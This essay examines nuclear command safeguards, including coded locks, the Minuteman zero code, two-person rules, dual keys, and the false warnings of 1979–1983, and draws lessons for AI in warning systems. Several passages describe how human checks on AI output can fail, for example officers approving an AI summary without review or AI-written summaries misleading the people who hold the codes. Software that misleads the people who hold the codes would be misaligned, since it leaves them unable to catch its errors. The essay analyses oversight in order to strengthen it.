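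Adoption was slow. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger found that several types of tactical weapon still had no PAL, and it took about two more years to fit them. Around 1981 roughly half of the American stockpile still lacked an electronic lock. The Navy was the last to install locks, in 1996 or 1997. Submarines on patrol are the hardest part of the force to reach, so a lock that needs a code from outside reduces positive control more there than on an airfield. The Navy installed its locks more than thirty years after Kennedy's order. Throughout that time, officials could truthfully say that the United States put coded locks on its nuclear weapons, even though some weapons had none.

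Coded locks still serve their original purpose of keeping American nuclear weapons abroad under American control. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation estimated in 2021 that about 100 American bombs remained in underground vaults at six bases in five NATO countries, with the United States holding the codes. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had thousands of nuclear weapons on its territory but not operational control of them, because Moscow similarly kept the codes and the command system.

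### The Minuteman code of eight zeros

The best-known story about these locks concerns the Minuteman, the main American land-based missile. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, recounts in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004) that he asked Robert McNamara about the missiles' locks in January 2004. McNamara answered that as defense secretary he had personally seen to their installation and considered them essential. Blair then told him that the locks had been there, but that Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, had set the code to eight zeros and everyone knew it. McNamara replied, "I am shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged."

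According to Blair, the launch checklist told crews to check that no digits other than zero had been accidentally dialed into the panel. Strategic Air Command worried more about a lock delaying an authorized launch than about an unauthorized launch. After leaving the Air Force in 1974, Blair pressed it to consider the risk of terrorists seizing a launch center, first in letters and then through Congress. He says the locks were activated in 1977.

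The Air Force later told the House Armed Services Committee that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile. This may contradict Blair's account outright, or it may be a narrower statement, since no crew has ever enabled a Minuteman for a wartime launch with any code. Blair and the Air Force may also mean different devices. Blair was describing a panel in the launch bunker. Another article in *War on the Rocks* distinguishes codes that unlock a missile from codes that unlock a warhead, which is what PALs do in the strict sense.

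Blair's account is probably right about the panel, because he is describing a check he carried out himself on duty. His account of the earlier years is weaker. He writes that the code stayed at zeros "during the height of the nuclear crises of the Cold War", but the worst of those, the Cuban missile crisis, was in October 1962. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) shows that in August 1963 officials were still waiting for a feasibility report before deciding whether to lock the missiles. McNamara's outrage doesn't corroborate the story, because he heard it from Blair. The checklists from those years could settle the question if the Air Force released them.

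Even with zeros on the panel, one officer could not have launched a missile alone, because the crews had other procedures to follow. But the zeros would have removed the barrier against a group, such as a crew acting together or terrorists in control of a launch center. If Blair is right, the organization responsible for the locks had disabled them because they got in the way of the mission, and the defense secretary who had ordered them did not find out for decades. A requirement that officers check an AI system's output could fail in the same way if their command regards the check mainly as a delay. It would remain on the checklist, but officers would approve the output without reviewing it.

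### British practice

Britain largely did without coded locks on its own weapons. The BBC reported in 2007 that the Royal Air Force's nuclear bombs, which stayed in service until 1998, had no coded lock, only a simple key. The British government considered PALs in the 1960s, but the Royal Navy objected to the suggestion that senior officers might disobey clear orders. Its missile submarines can reportedly still launch without a code from London.

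The absence of coded locks on Britain's own weapons fits its plans for the destruction of its government. A submarine commander who opens the prime minister's letter after an attack must be able to act on it, and could not if the weapons needed a code from the destroyed government. Control therefore depends on the crew's discipline and on what its members require of one another. Kennedy's order covered American weapons assigned to British forces, so on paper at least, those forces were to have locks on the American weapons they might use but not on their own.

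It is hard to say which country chose better. No British officer is known to have tried to misuse a nuclear weapon, but the same is true of the American officers who spent years with unlocked ones. Unauthorized use is so rare that its absence shows very little about how much risk a lock removes.

### A valid code and a false warning

*War on the Rocks* distinguishes the authority to use nuclear weapons, which is legal and political, from the ability to use them, which is physical. A PAL withholds the ability from people who lack the authority. It does not limit the person at the top, so even perfect locks on every American weapon would not have removed the power Richard Nixon described in November 1973. Lewis and Tertrais open their study with his remark to a group of congressmen that he could pick up a telephone and 25 minutes later 70 million people would be dead.

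A lock also cannot test the reasons for an order. In 1979, two years after the Minuteman locks were activated by Blair's account, William Odom of the White House national security staff argued against launching those missiles quickly in response to electronic warnings, because he thought the warning systems were not good enough (National Security Archive, 2019). If the president had believed a false warning and ordered a launch, the codes would have been genuine and the locks would not have stopped the missiles.

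In the case of AI, this history partly supports the official view. A program without the code cannot arm a locked weapon, however badly it malfunctions, so PALs are a barrier to a machine acting on its own. But the barrier depends on who holds the code, which was Wiesner's question. Computers already encrypt and relay launch orders. If a government also let software decide when to release the codes, the locks would open for the software as they do for a president. A promise of human control over the launch decision would be stronger if it specified that only people can release the codes.

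The locks do not protect against software that misleads the people who hold the codes. An order based on a distorted warning, the main risk in the upstream view, is still fully authorized, and longer codes or fewer allowed attempts would not make such an order less likely.

It would also be difficult to build an equivalent lock for information. A PAL only has to compare the code entered with one chosen in advance, but nobody knows the right answer to a missile warning when it arrives. A government could make the release of codes conditional on evidence, for example by requiring radar to confirm what the satellites reported. But then a broken or destroyed radar could block retaliation against a real attack, and commanders would object for the same reason they objected to the first PALs. The condition would also be only as reliable as the sensors and the software that interprets their data.

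## What two-person rules and dual keys control

A coded lock can only check whether two codes match, but a second person can in principle question whether an order makes sense. Two-person rules are common in nuclear forces, though they usually serve a narrower purpose than judging orders.

The two-person rule requires two members of the same force, under the same commander, to act together. A dual-key arrangement requires two governments to act, so either can stop a launch. A Minuteman missile needs two keys, but it isn't a dual-key weapon in this sense because both officers serve in the US Air Force.

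The two-person rule covers maintenance, guarding and transport as well as launch. The US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) forbids anyone from being alone where they could tamper with a nuclear weapon. Each member of the team must know the safety requirements of the task, be able to promptly detect an incorrect or unauthorized act, and step in to stop it. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) also bars people with access to secret information about the weapons' vulnerabilities from any two-person team that could reach a weapon.

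### The Thor missiles in Britain

In February 1958 Britain agreed to host 60 American Thor missiles, which could carry a 1.44-megaton warhead 1,500 miles. The Labour opposition was attacking the government for having so little control over American nuclear operations in Britain. During the negotiations, British officials therefore asked for a paragraph "which would at least appear to give the UK some physical control" over missiles at American bases (Twigge and Scott, 2000, *The Other Other Missiles of October*).

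Launch therefore required a joint decision, backed by two keys. A Royal Air Force (RAF) officer's key started the launch sequence, and an American officer's key armed the warhead. According to the Harrington Museum's *Thor in the United Kingdom*, the British crew would have received the prime minister's order through RAF Bomber Command, and the American officer would have received a separate coded order from the president through the US 7th Air Division. Each side would have checked that its own government had decided to launch.

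Planners at first meant to store the warheads away from the missiles, but Thor would have needed 24 to 57 hours to get ready, compared with 15 minutes with the warhead in place. British intelligence expected only 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack, and in May 1960 the government decided to fit the warheads. American custody then depended on a single key, as it did for some other missiles in allied units. Britain also had a key.

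The American veto was weaker than the British one. Twigge and Scott think it "perhaps not impossible" that a British crew could have armed its missiles without American consent, since the Thors never received permissive action links. In 1960 an RAF officer armed one by accident, and technicians then corrected the fault in all the missiles. It was practically inconceivable that the Americans could have armed the missiles without British consent, because only one American took part in each launch.

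The dual keys let either government veto a launch, but not an alert that the Soviet Union might have taken for preparations to attack. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, Air Marshal Kenneth Cross, the head of Bomber Command, brought 59 of the 60 Thors to 15 minutes' readiness, apparently without consulting the American authorities. American officers in Britain would have known, but historians have found no sign that senior officials in Washington did. Cross seems to have acted within his authority.

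### The Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey

The United States also placed 30 Jupiter missiles in Italy and 15 in Turkey, under NATO's supreme commander in Europe. Bernstein notes in *Cuban Missile Crisis* that Turkey owned its missiles while the United States kept custody of the warheads. In early 1959 Henry Owen, a State Department planner, warned that Turkey would gain a lasting power to start a general war by firing missiles "in haste or error". The State Department later pressed Defense Secretary Robert McNamara for safeguards, and he replied that the Pentagon was using the best feasible controls. According to the National Security Archive (2019), he probably meant a two-key system and other measures already in use in Italy.

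President Kennedy did not want to rely on these safeguards alone. On 22 October 1962, hours before he announced the blockade of Cuba, he told Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, to have new orders sent to the Jupiter sites. The History News Network's *The President Makes Certain that His Orders Have Been Carried Out* recounts the exchange. Nitze replied that the Joint Chiefs objected because standing orders already ruled out a launch without the president's approval. Kennedy insisted because he feared that the Soviet Union might strike the sites in reprisal for an American attack on Cuba, and that the men there would "think the United States is under attack" and fire. Within an hour, General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, ordered American custodians to destroy or disable the weapons if anyone tried to fire them without the president's specific authorization.

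A second key would not have helped much in the situation Kennedy feared, because an American and a Turkish officer under the same bombardment and cut off from their capitals could have drawn the same wrong conclusion.

The Jupiter and Thor missiles were gone by the end of 1963, but NATO kept the idea of two channels. Under the US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), an American unit in Europe hands a weapon to an allied unit only after valid orders arrive through both the NATO and American chains of command.

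### What launch crews check

A Minuteman crew consists of two officers in an underground launch center. The table combines the Cold War procedure in the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* with other well-known features of the system.

| Step | What the crew establishes |
|---|---|
| A coded launch message arrives, and the officers compare it with a sealed authenticator | The order is authentic |
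| They open a safe that has a separate lock for each of them, and take out the two launch keys | Both officers are taking part |
| The commander calls out the codes and the deputy repeats them | Both have the same message |
| They turn their keys at the same moment, at switches 12 feet apart | Both are willing to act |
| A second launch center or an airborne command post sends its own "vote" | Someone outside has also accepted the order |

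No one checks at any step whether an attack is really under way or whether the order is wise. The same is true on American missile submarines, where officers authenticate the message, the captain gives permission to fire and another officer pulls the trigger. A submerged crew probably knows even less about events outside.

In the Air Force article *The myth of the big red button*, Wiese says that the second vote stops one crew from "going rogue", but that a crew that refuses can't block an authorized launch. The screening program for nuclear personnel removes both people who might launch without an order and people who would be "less likely to turn keys when ordered". This is sensible if the aim is reliable retaliation, but it means that the Air Force selects the second person partly for their willingness to agree.

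The Pentagon's 2024 instruction has the same limit. It requires measures to prevent any deliberate launch except on war orders or "when directed by competent authority", so a presidential order based on a false warning would meet its standard.

### B-59

The most famous case of a second opinion in a nuclear crisis occurred aboard the Soviet submarine B-59 on 27 October 1962, when American forces were trying to make it surface near Cuba. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo, and its captain, Valentin Savitsky, needed the consent of the other two senior officers on board to fire it, according to Peace News. They were Ivan Maslennikov, the deputy political officer, and Vasily Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine brigade.

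When the story reached the Western press in 2002, the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers* quoted the historian Thomas Blanton as saying that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world". The testimony is less definite. It comes mainly from Vadim Orlov, an officer on the submarine, whose recollections appear in *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (Mozgovoi, 2002). Orlov remembered Savitsky shouting, "We're going to blast them now!" Savitsky then got his anger under control, consulted Arkhipov and Maslennikov, and himself decided to surface.

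The National Security Archive calls Orlov's description of the torpedo order "controversial". But Peace News compared it with the recollections of two other Soviet officers, Leonenko and Mikhailov, and found that all three agree on the main point, that Savitsky ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo while the submarine was still submerged, then changed his mind.

Arkhipov gave his own account at a Moscow conference in 1997. He began by attacking a 1995 newspaper article about the submarines' nuclear orders as a vile attempt at denigration (Arkhipov (1997), in *Presentation at the Conference on the Cuban Missile Crisis*), so he may have wanted to protect the crews' reputation. In the passages that the History News Network quotes, he describes American planes flying 20 to 30 meters above the conning tower, firing more than 300 shells and blinding the men on the bridge with searchlights.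 "It was a shock," he said. The National Security Archive thinks the talk implicitly confirms that Savitsky could have used the torpedo that night, but Arkhipov avoided describing his own role.

The officers therefore agree fairly well that Savitsky came close to using the torpedo and then drew back. They agree less about when the danger was greatest, since Orlov describes a scene in the submerged submarine and Arkhipov describes one on the bridge after it had surfaced. None of these accounts establishes that Arkhipov vetoed an order to fire. He may have done so, he may have calmed Savitsky down, or Savitsky may have calmed down by himself.

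If Arkhipov did make the difference, it was because he could contribute independent judgment, even though he had no independent information. He was in the same submarine as Savitsky, under the same attack, but he was not one of Savitsky's crew. Savitsky needed his consent, which gave Savitsky a reason to stop and ask. The Thor officers would have had some independent information, because each received an order from a different government. Minuteman crews have little independent information or judgment, since every crew receives the same order and the Air Force expects all of them to obey it.

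### Integrity, containment and soundness

Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, sorts nuclear safeguards into three types:

- *Integrity of command* ensures that forces act only on genuine orders, for example by authenticating messages.
- *Containment* limits how much of the force any one person or system can turn to the wrong use.
- *Soundness of command* checks the orders that come from the top, either by requiring a second party's agreement or by letting subordinates refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality.

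Coded locks and message authentication provide integrity. The two-person rule and the second launch vote mostly provide containment, because they stop a single officer or crew from launching alone. Dual keys provide soundness most clearly, at least when both governments have time to think.

Torges argues that leaders have good reason to adopt integrity and containment because these protect their own control. They often resist soundness because it constrains them, and it usually can't be introduced without their agreement. The Thor missile fits this argument well. It could not reach the Soviet Union from the United States, so Washington needed British territory, and Britain could ask for a veto in return. Nobody has such leverage over an American president, who still needs no second person's consent to order a launch.

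There are reasons for resistance besides self-interest. A crew free to judge the president's order might also refuse a justified one, and an enemy who expected refusals might be less afraid of retaliation.

Torges is mainly concerned with conventional forces that replace soldiers with perfectly loyal machines. Soldiers can question an order that doesn't fit what they see on the ground, carry it out slowly, or refuse it if it is plainly unlawful. An army of machines would lack this protection, and one corrupted order could spread through all of it. In nuclear forces, automating the Minuteman crews would remove less judgment than automating the warning officers, because the crews see almost nothing but the order.

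### Two people with one machine summary

The Air Force counts someone as a second person only if they can promptly detect an incorrect act. Suppose two qualified warning officers must agree before a warning goes any further, and both read the same AI-written assessment, which leaves out the fact that radar shows nothing. By analogy, an officer who has no way to detect an incorrect summary shouldn't count as a check on it.

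In a report based on interviews with 32 experts, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2025) describes a similar concern about having a human in the loop. Adding a second human who relies on the same information does not remove that concern.

How much the second officer adds depends on how often the two make the same mistake. If each misses a share *p* of the machine's errors, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, the chance that both miss an error is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). With an invented miss rate of 10 percent, both officers miss 1 percent of the errors if their misses are unrelated, 5.5 percent if the correlation is 0.5, and 10 percent if it is 1, which is no better than one officer alone. Sharing a summary probably raises the correlation, because neither officer sees what the summary leaves out. The correlation may still be below 1, since one officer might find the assessment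 odd and ask to see the radar data.

An experiment could test how much a second officer helps when both rely on the same machine summary. Researchers would give trained pairs a series of simulated warnings under realistic time limits, with errors planted in some of the summaries. Some pairs would share one summary. In others, one officer would work from the raw data, or the two would have summaries from different models. Each officer would record a judgment before talking to the other, so that researchers could separate the effect of the shared summary from deference to a senior colleague. If pairs with a shared summary missed planted errors almost as often as single officers did, the second officer would be adding little protection against those errors.

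The experiment should also include cases where the attack is real, because two officers who judge independently will together reject more genuine warnings than either would alone. If both must accept a warning, and each independently rejects 5 percent of genuine ones, almost 10 percent of genuine warnings would stop with them. A command could reduce that share by letting either officer pass a warning upward, along with the other's disagreement and the reasons for it.

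## What stopped false warnings from leading to launch

Two officers who read the same faulty summary may both believe it. During the American false warnings of 1979 and 1980, officers could usually compare the computer's summary with data directly from the satellites and radars. This comparison was the most important safeguard in the well-documented cases, but it could not have exposed every error.

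### The conference system

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) gives the fullest public account of American warning procedure at the time. Gary Hart, a Democrat, and Barry Goldwater, a Republican, wrote it for the Senate Armed Services Committee after two false alarms that June. Four command posts evaluated warnings: NORAD, Strategic Air Command (SAC), the National Military Command Center at the Pentagon, and an alternate center in Maryland. The warning satellites and the newest radars, which watched for missiles from submarines, sent their data to all four. Other sensors reported only to NORAD, which analyzed the data from all the sensors and sent the results to the other three posts. An officer at SAC therefore had two displays that would show a submarine attack, one fed directly by the sensors and one by NORAD's computers.

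If anything suggested a threat, the posts held a conference by telephone. There were three levels:

- In a *missile display conference*, duty officers compared what they saw until NORAD's commander judged whether there was a threat.
- A *threat assessment conference* brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started the first steps to help forces survive an attack.
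- A *missile attack conference* would have brought in all the senior officials, including the president.

| Conferences | 1979 | January to June 1980 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 | 3,703 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 | 147 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The posts held about seven display conferences a day, and almost all ended at the lowest level. Many began because a satellite had detected a natural phenomenon that resembled a missile's heat. Engineers can't simply make the satellites less sensitive, because the satellites might then miss a real launch.

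The routine conferences all began with something a sensor had picked up or with a change to the sensors themselves. NORAD officials guessed that faults inside the computers and communications equipment produced false information two or three times a year, but nobody kept records of these faults before June 1980. Such faults caused two of the four threat assessment conferences.

*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, the investigative office of Congress, lists a fifth threat assessment conference, held on 6 June 1980. This is probably a mistake, since a White House memo written that afternoon, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), records that officers kept the alarm from reaching that level.

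### Two warnings that ended with an impact time

At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon command center telephoned Colonel William Odom, the military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. One of three radars on the West Coast had reported, with "high confidence", a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The radar was actually tracking part of an old rocket falling out of orbit.

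Under the rules, the duty officer should have started another call, code-named NUCFLASH, to bring in Brzezinski, Defense Secretary Harold Brown and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. He considered it, but no second radar confirmed the track, and the predicted time of impact was passing. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski that it was "chilling" to hear NORAD repeat its confidence and to wonder what to do with the four or five minutes left. A few weeks earlier, another radar had reported a falling space object as a threat, also with high confidence. Odom could have put the president on the line at once, but the data would have been too uncertain for the president to make a confident decision.

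Waiting carried a fairly low risk in this case because the supposed missile was heading for the sea. If the radar had predicted an impact on Washington, the officer would have had the same evidence but a much stronger reason to wake the president.

On the night of 14 March 1980, the Soviet Union launched several missiles from near the Kuril Islands as part of its training, and the possible landing area of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Officers called a threat assessment conference, SAC raised its readiness, and the president's airborne command post began to roll. The conference lasted five minutes, until the missiles came down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, thought that the officers might have avoided calling the conference but had been prudent to call it. Because the launch was real, a second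 sensor would have confirmed it and not dispelled the warning, so the officers had to find out where the missiles were going.

### Simulated attack data in November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at several command posts showed a massive Soviet attack. According to the U.S. Space Force, the false alarm began when a planned test of new warning software simulated a third world war on an off-line backup system. The simulated data somehow reached the live display.

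Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape, and many later accounts repeat this. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls the story a distortion, because the data came from software then being tested and no one ever explained how it reached the live display. After four months of investigation, NORAD's commander, General James Hartinger, wrote that his staff could not reproduce the failure. In the letter, which the National Security Archive has published, he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. The cause matters for prevention because a command can retrain a careless operator but can't be sure it has fixed a fault it doesn't understand. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing but had not received the money.

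Brown explained the incident to Carter in a secret memo, attached to Odom (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*. The simulated attack was realistic enough that NORAD's crew did not immediately recognize it as false. They began the procedures for a mass attack, and the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference. Within about a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the warning satellites were working normally but showed none of the launches. The radars were also working and had detected no submarine missiles, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 of them on the way. This could not happen in a real attack, and in less than six minutes the officers concluded that the warning was false.

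The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives a slightly longer time of eight minutes for NORAD to assess that no strategic attack was under way. A National Security Archive headline instead has NORAD concluding after eight minutes that an "attack was underway", which would mean that the center responsible for judging warnings had confirmed a false one. The headline most likely dropped the word "no", since it contradicts both Brown's memo and the Air Force chronology.

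Accounts also conflict about how far the forces reacted. At least ten fighters took off to defend North American airspace, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* describes missile crews on heightened alert and bomber crews going to their planes. Brown wrote in secret within two weeks of the incident, which makes his version more credible, but he was also defending his department. Official accounts of the incident contained errors. For example, the State Department wrongly told NATO allies that the fighters had taken off because of an earlier alert.

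Brown assured Carter that this kind of incident could not recur, because nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone first. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes how, four months later, test data entered the system as real on two consecutive days. On 5 March a radar's computer processed a simulated target as real. On 6 March a switch at a ground station in Australia was in the wrong position. The second error caused no alarm because, under the new rules, all the command posts had received 72 hours' notice of the test and were already talking on an open line, which made the test data much easier to recognize.

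### The faulty chip in June 1980

At about 2:25 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980, SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes SAC ordered its bomber and tanker crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The screen then cleared, and SAC told the crews to shut down the engines but stay on board.

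The warnings soon came back. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles six minutes after the first alarm. Six minutes after that, the Pentagon's screen showed 200 submarine-launched missiles, and then 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly landed.

The false warning came from a message that NORAD sent continuously to check its lines to the other posts. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A failing 46-cent chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random, so 000 could become 002 or 200. The sensors and NORAD's main computer were working correctly, and NORAD's own screens, which received their data by another route, never showed the false attack. NORAD's officers therefore had good reason to think there was no attack, but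 they couldn't see the false data their equipment was sending to the other posts.

Hart and Goldwater report that all the command posts disbelieved the data within minutes, because of three observations:

1. The sensors had detected no missiles.
2. The numbers on the displays did not follow any sequence that a real attack would produce.
3. Different command posts had significantly different numbers.

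The second and third observations were possible only because the error was random. If the chip had sent every post the same plausible number, officers would have had only the first observation to go on. The November alarm was closer to that case because it came from a scenario designed to look like a war.

Although the officers did not believe the warning, it took them half an hour to end the incident. Defense Secretary Brown wrote in *False Missile Alerts* (1980) that they recognized the error within two or three minutes. Yet the Pentagon's duty officer called a display conference about 14 minutes after the first alarm, and ten minutes later he raised it to a threat assessment conference. Hart and Goldwater explain this as a way to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) calls that explanation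 "way too generous". By then, NORAD had already told the others more than once that there was no attack. The higher conference also triggered further steps, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off and stayed in the air for hours.

NORAD then ran its computers in the same configuration to reproduce the fault, with a new program meant to detect it. On 6 June the fault returned and the program missed it. SAC again sent its crews to start their engines, even though everyone knew by then that the system was producing false warnings. A display conference resolved the warning for the other posts in four minutes, but SAC took 17 minutes to resolve it.

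Brown defended SAC's reaction by arguing that armed bombers now waited on runways instead of in the air, so they could escape an attack only if crews reacted to every warning, however doubtful. This is a reasonable argument for starting engines, which crews can easily reverse. But if crews react to every warning, an alert bomber force is not evidence that anyone believes an attack is coming, and Soviet officers might not have known that. When reporters asked whether Soviet officers might respond to an American alert and start a chain reaction, a defense official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

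Most of the repairs made it easier to notice a false message:

- NORAD changed the line-check message so that it no longer resembled an attack warning.
- A new display let NORAD's officers see what their equipment was sending, and an alarm sounded if it sent any missile numbers.
- The command posts kept a telephone line open to one another, according to a fact sheet that the National Security Archive has published.
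- SAC would no longer raise its readiness on NORAD's computer display alone. It also needed either NORAD's stated confidence in the warning or data direct from the sensors, according to Budura (1980), in *3/6 June False Indications*.

These changes were useful even if the diagnosis was wrong. Brown told Carter in July that tests had not made the suspect circuit fail again, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. Podvig also points out that stray 2s don't explain why one screen showed six missiles on 6 June, or why another showed 9,000 for a few seconds on 28 May.

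### The Moon, the Sun and a weather rocket

The oldest well-known case is from 5 October 1960, when a new early-warning radar in Greenland reported dozens of Soviet missiles. NORAD went to its highest alert, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*. The radar had picked up echoes from the Moon, which was rising over Norway. Officers soon realized the report was false, but the short published accounts don't explain what first made them doubt it. The infrared satellites that later provided a second kind of evidence did not yet exist.

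Sunlight probably caused the most famous false warning. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite reported a missile launch from a base in Montana and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel and software engineer, was in charge of the bunker near Moscow where staff had to validate such warnings. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) reconstructs what the satellite detected. The satellite viewed the American missile fields at a very low angle, which normally kept reflected sunlight from swamping its sensors. Near the autumn equinox, though, the Sun, the missile fields and the satellite could line up, and high clouds would then reflect sunlight toward the satellite.

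Petrov judged the alarm to be false. He had learned to expect a massive American attack, and he reasoned that nobody would start a war with five missiles. He also distrusted the satellite system because it had gone into service before it was ready. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) adds that Soviet ground radars showed nothing, but this was probably little help to him when he had to decide. The radars could give about 15 minutes' warning of an attack and the satellites perhaps 30, so a missile would have been in flight for about 15 minutes before the radars could detect it. Petrov reportedly had ten minutes to decide. If these figures are right, the radars could not have detected a real attack before his deadline, and the lack of a detection confirmed his judgment only later.

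He admitted that the decision was partly an educated guess. The small number of missiles was good evidence against an all-out attack, but an enemy might conceivably have fired a few first to destroy Soviet command posts.

Popular accounts often exaggerate Petrov's position. He said in 2004 that "foreigners tend to exaggerate my heroism." The satellite system probably sent its warnings to the General Staff automatically, and officers there seem to have called him for more information, although the Arms Control Association describes him as refusing to pass the alert to Moscow. At least three levels of command stood above his bunker. Soviet forces at the time were also organized mainly to retaliate after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, which makes a launch on a satellite warning alone unlikely. Petrov gave his superiors a correct judgment under great pressure, but nobody knows what they would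 have done if he had confirmed the attack.

Investigators later criticized Petrov for not writing down events as they happened. He believed they wanted a scapegoat, since rewarding him would have meant blaming the system's designers. Other officers who heard of this would have learned that correctly departing from the expected response could still harm their careers. The technical repair was better. The next year the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite that viewed the missile fields from a very different angle, so that sunlight could not cause false alarms from both at once.

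In the last of these cases, Russian radars detected a real rocket. It was a large weather rocket launched off the coast of Norway on 25 January 1995, and it resembled the first phase of an American attack. According to Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019), President Boris Yeltsin reported that he activated his mobile nuclear command system in response. If he did, this warning went further up the chain than any of the American ones above, none of which reached the president while it lasted. As with the Soviet tests of March 1980, more sensors would only have confirmed that something had taken off. The rocket's path would have shown after a while that it wasn't attacking Russia, but the account doesn't record what persuaded Yeltsin's officers of this.

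### Which safeguards helped

The table leaves out the alarms of 1960 and 1995, because too little is public about how officers exposed those errors.

| Warning | Other sensors contradicted it | The pattern looked wrong | Posts had different data | Waiting helped | Someone departed from the expected procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 October 1979 | Yes, no second radar confirmed it | Not recorded | Not recorded | Yes | Yes, the duty officer |
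| 9 November 1979 | Yes, within about a minute | Not at first | Yes, sensor data against NORAD's display | A little | Not recorded |
| 14 March 1980 | No, the launches were real | Partly | Not recorded | Yes | No |
| 3 June 1980 | Yes, from the start | Yes | Yes | Not needed | No |
| 26 September 1983 | Probably too late for the decision | Yes, only five missiles | Not recorded | Not recorded | Yes, by Petrov's account |

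Direct sensor data helped most when the fault was in the computers or communications, because officers could bypass the faulty part. Checking this data would be less useful if AI merged it before anyone saw it. When the false warning came from a single sensor, as in October 1979 and in 1983, officers needed another sensor or a reason to distrust the first.

It is harder to tell whether political calm helped. The Union of Concerned Scientists describes tensions as low in November 1979, while the National Security Archive writes that they had worsened over the previous year. By June 1980 the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan. Petrov's alarm came at one of the tensest times of the Cold War, a few weeks after Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner, and he still judged correctly that it was false. So calm was not essential to recognizing an error. But none of these five warnings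 came during a direct military confrontation between the superpowers. Some false warnings involving NORAD during the Cuban missile crisis would be a better test of whether calm matters, though they remained virtually unknown for many years.

Departures from procedure are also hard to turn into a rule. The duty officer in October 1979 and Petrov both did less than their instructions seemed to require, and both were right. In June 1980, officers twice followed procedure and sent crews to their bombers. Podvig thinks it might have helped if the checklist had let officers report that they didn't trust the system and couldn't explain its behavior. That option would make it easier for officers to voice doubt without breaking a rule.

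Hart and Goldwater were more cautious about relying on judgment. Officers under extreme pressure need checklists that others have thought through in advance, but no checklist can cover every situation. The senators also worried that an enemy might feed false data into the system before a real attack, leading officers to dismiss both. Brown shared part of this concern and told Carter he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause anyone to ignore a real warning. But training officers to expect false data from an enemy might make them slower to dismiss a false warning.

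### Luck or design

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States was "in no way" close to nuclear war in June 1980. The electronics had failed, but people had judged the data correctly and prevented any irrevocable step. Brown told Carter there was "no chance" that ambiguous computer information would lead to an irretrievable action. Huessy concludes more broadly in *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report* that people have greatly exaggerated these near misses, since no warning ever led to a missile attack conference.

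The senators' conclusion is well supported for June 1980. A launch would have required many more steps, including a higher-level conference and a presidential order, and the officers had already stopped believing the warning. But the claim that there was "no chance" of a mistake goes beyond the evidence. It assumes that officers would always recognize an error in time, even one that looked more like a real attack.

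The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarizes, argues that officials might have reacted more strongly if the false alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious crisis. He thinks the military blamed cheap chips and individual mistakes when it should have examined the system's design. Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, adds that safeguards weakened in the late 1970s, when planners made launch under attack part of the war plans. General Lee Butler, who later commanded SAC, credited the world's survival of the Cold War to "skill, luck and divine intervention", and suspected that divine intervention had contributed most.

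An alarm may have come closer to reaching the president than Hart and Goldwater's report implies. Robert Gates, a former White House aide who later became defense secretary, wrote in his memoirs that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report roughly 250 incoming Soviet missiles. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to strike back and was a minute from phoning Carter when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed nothing.

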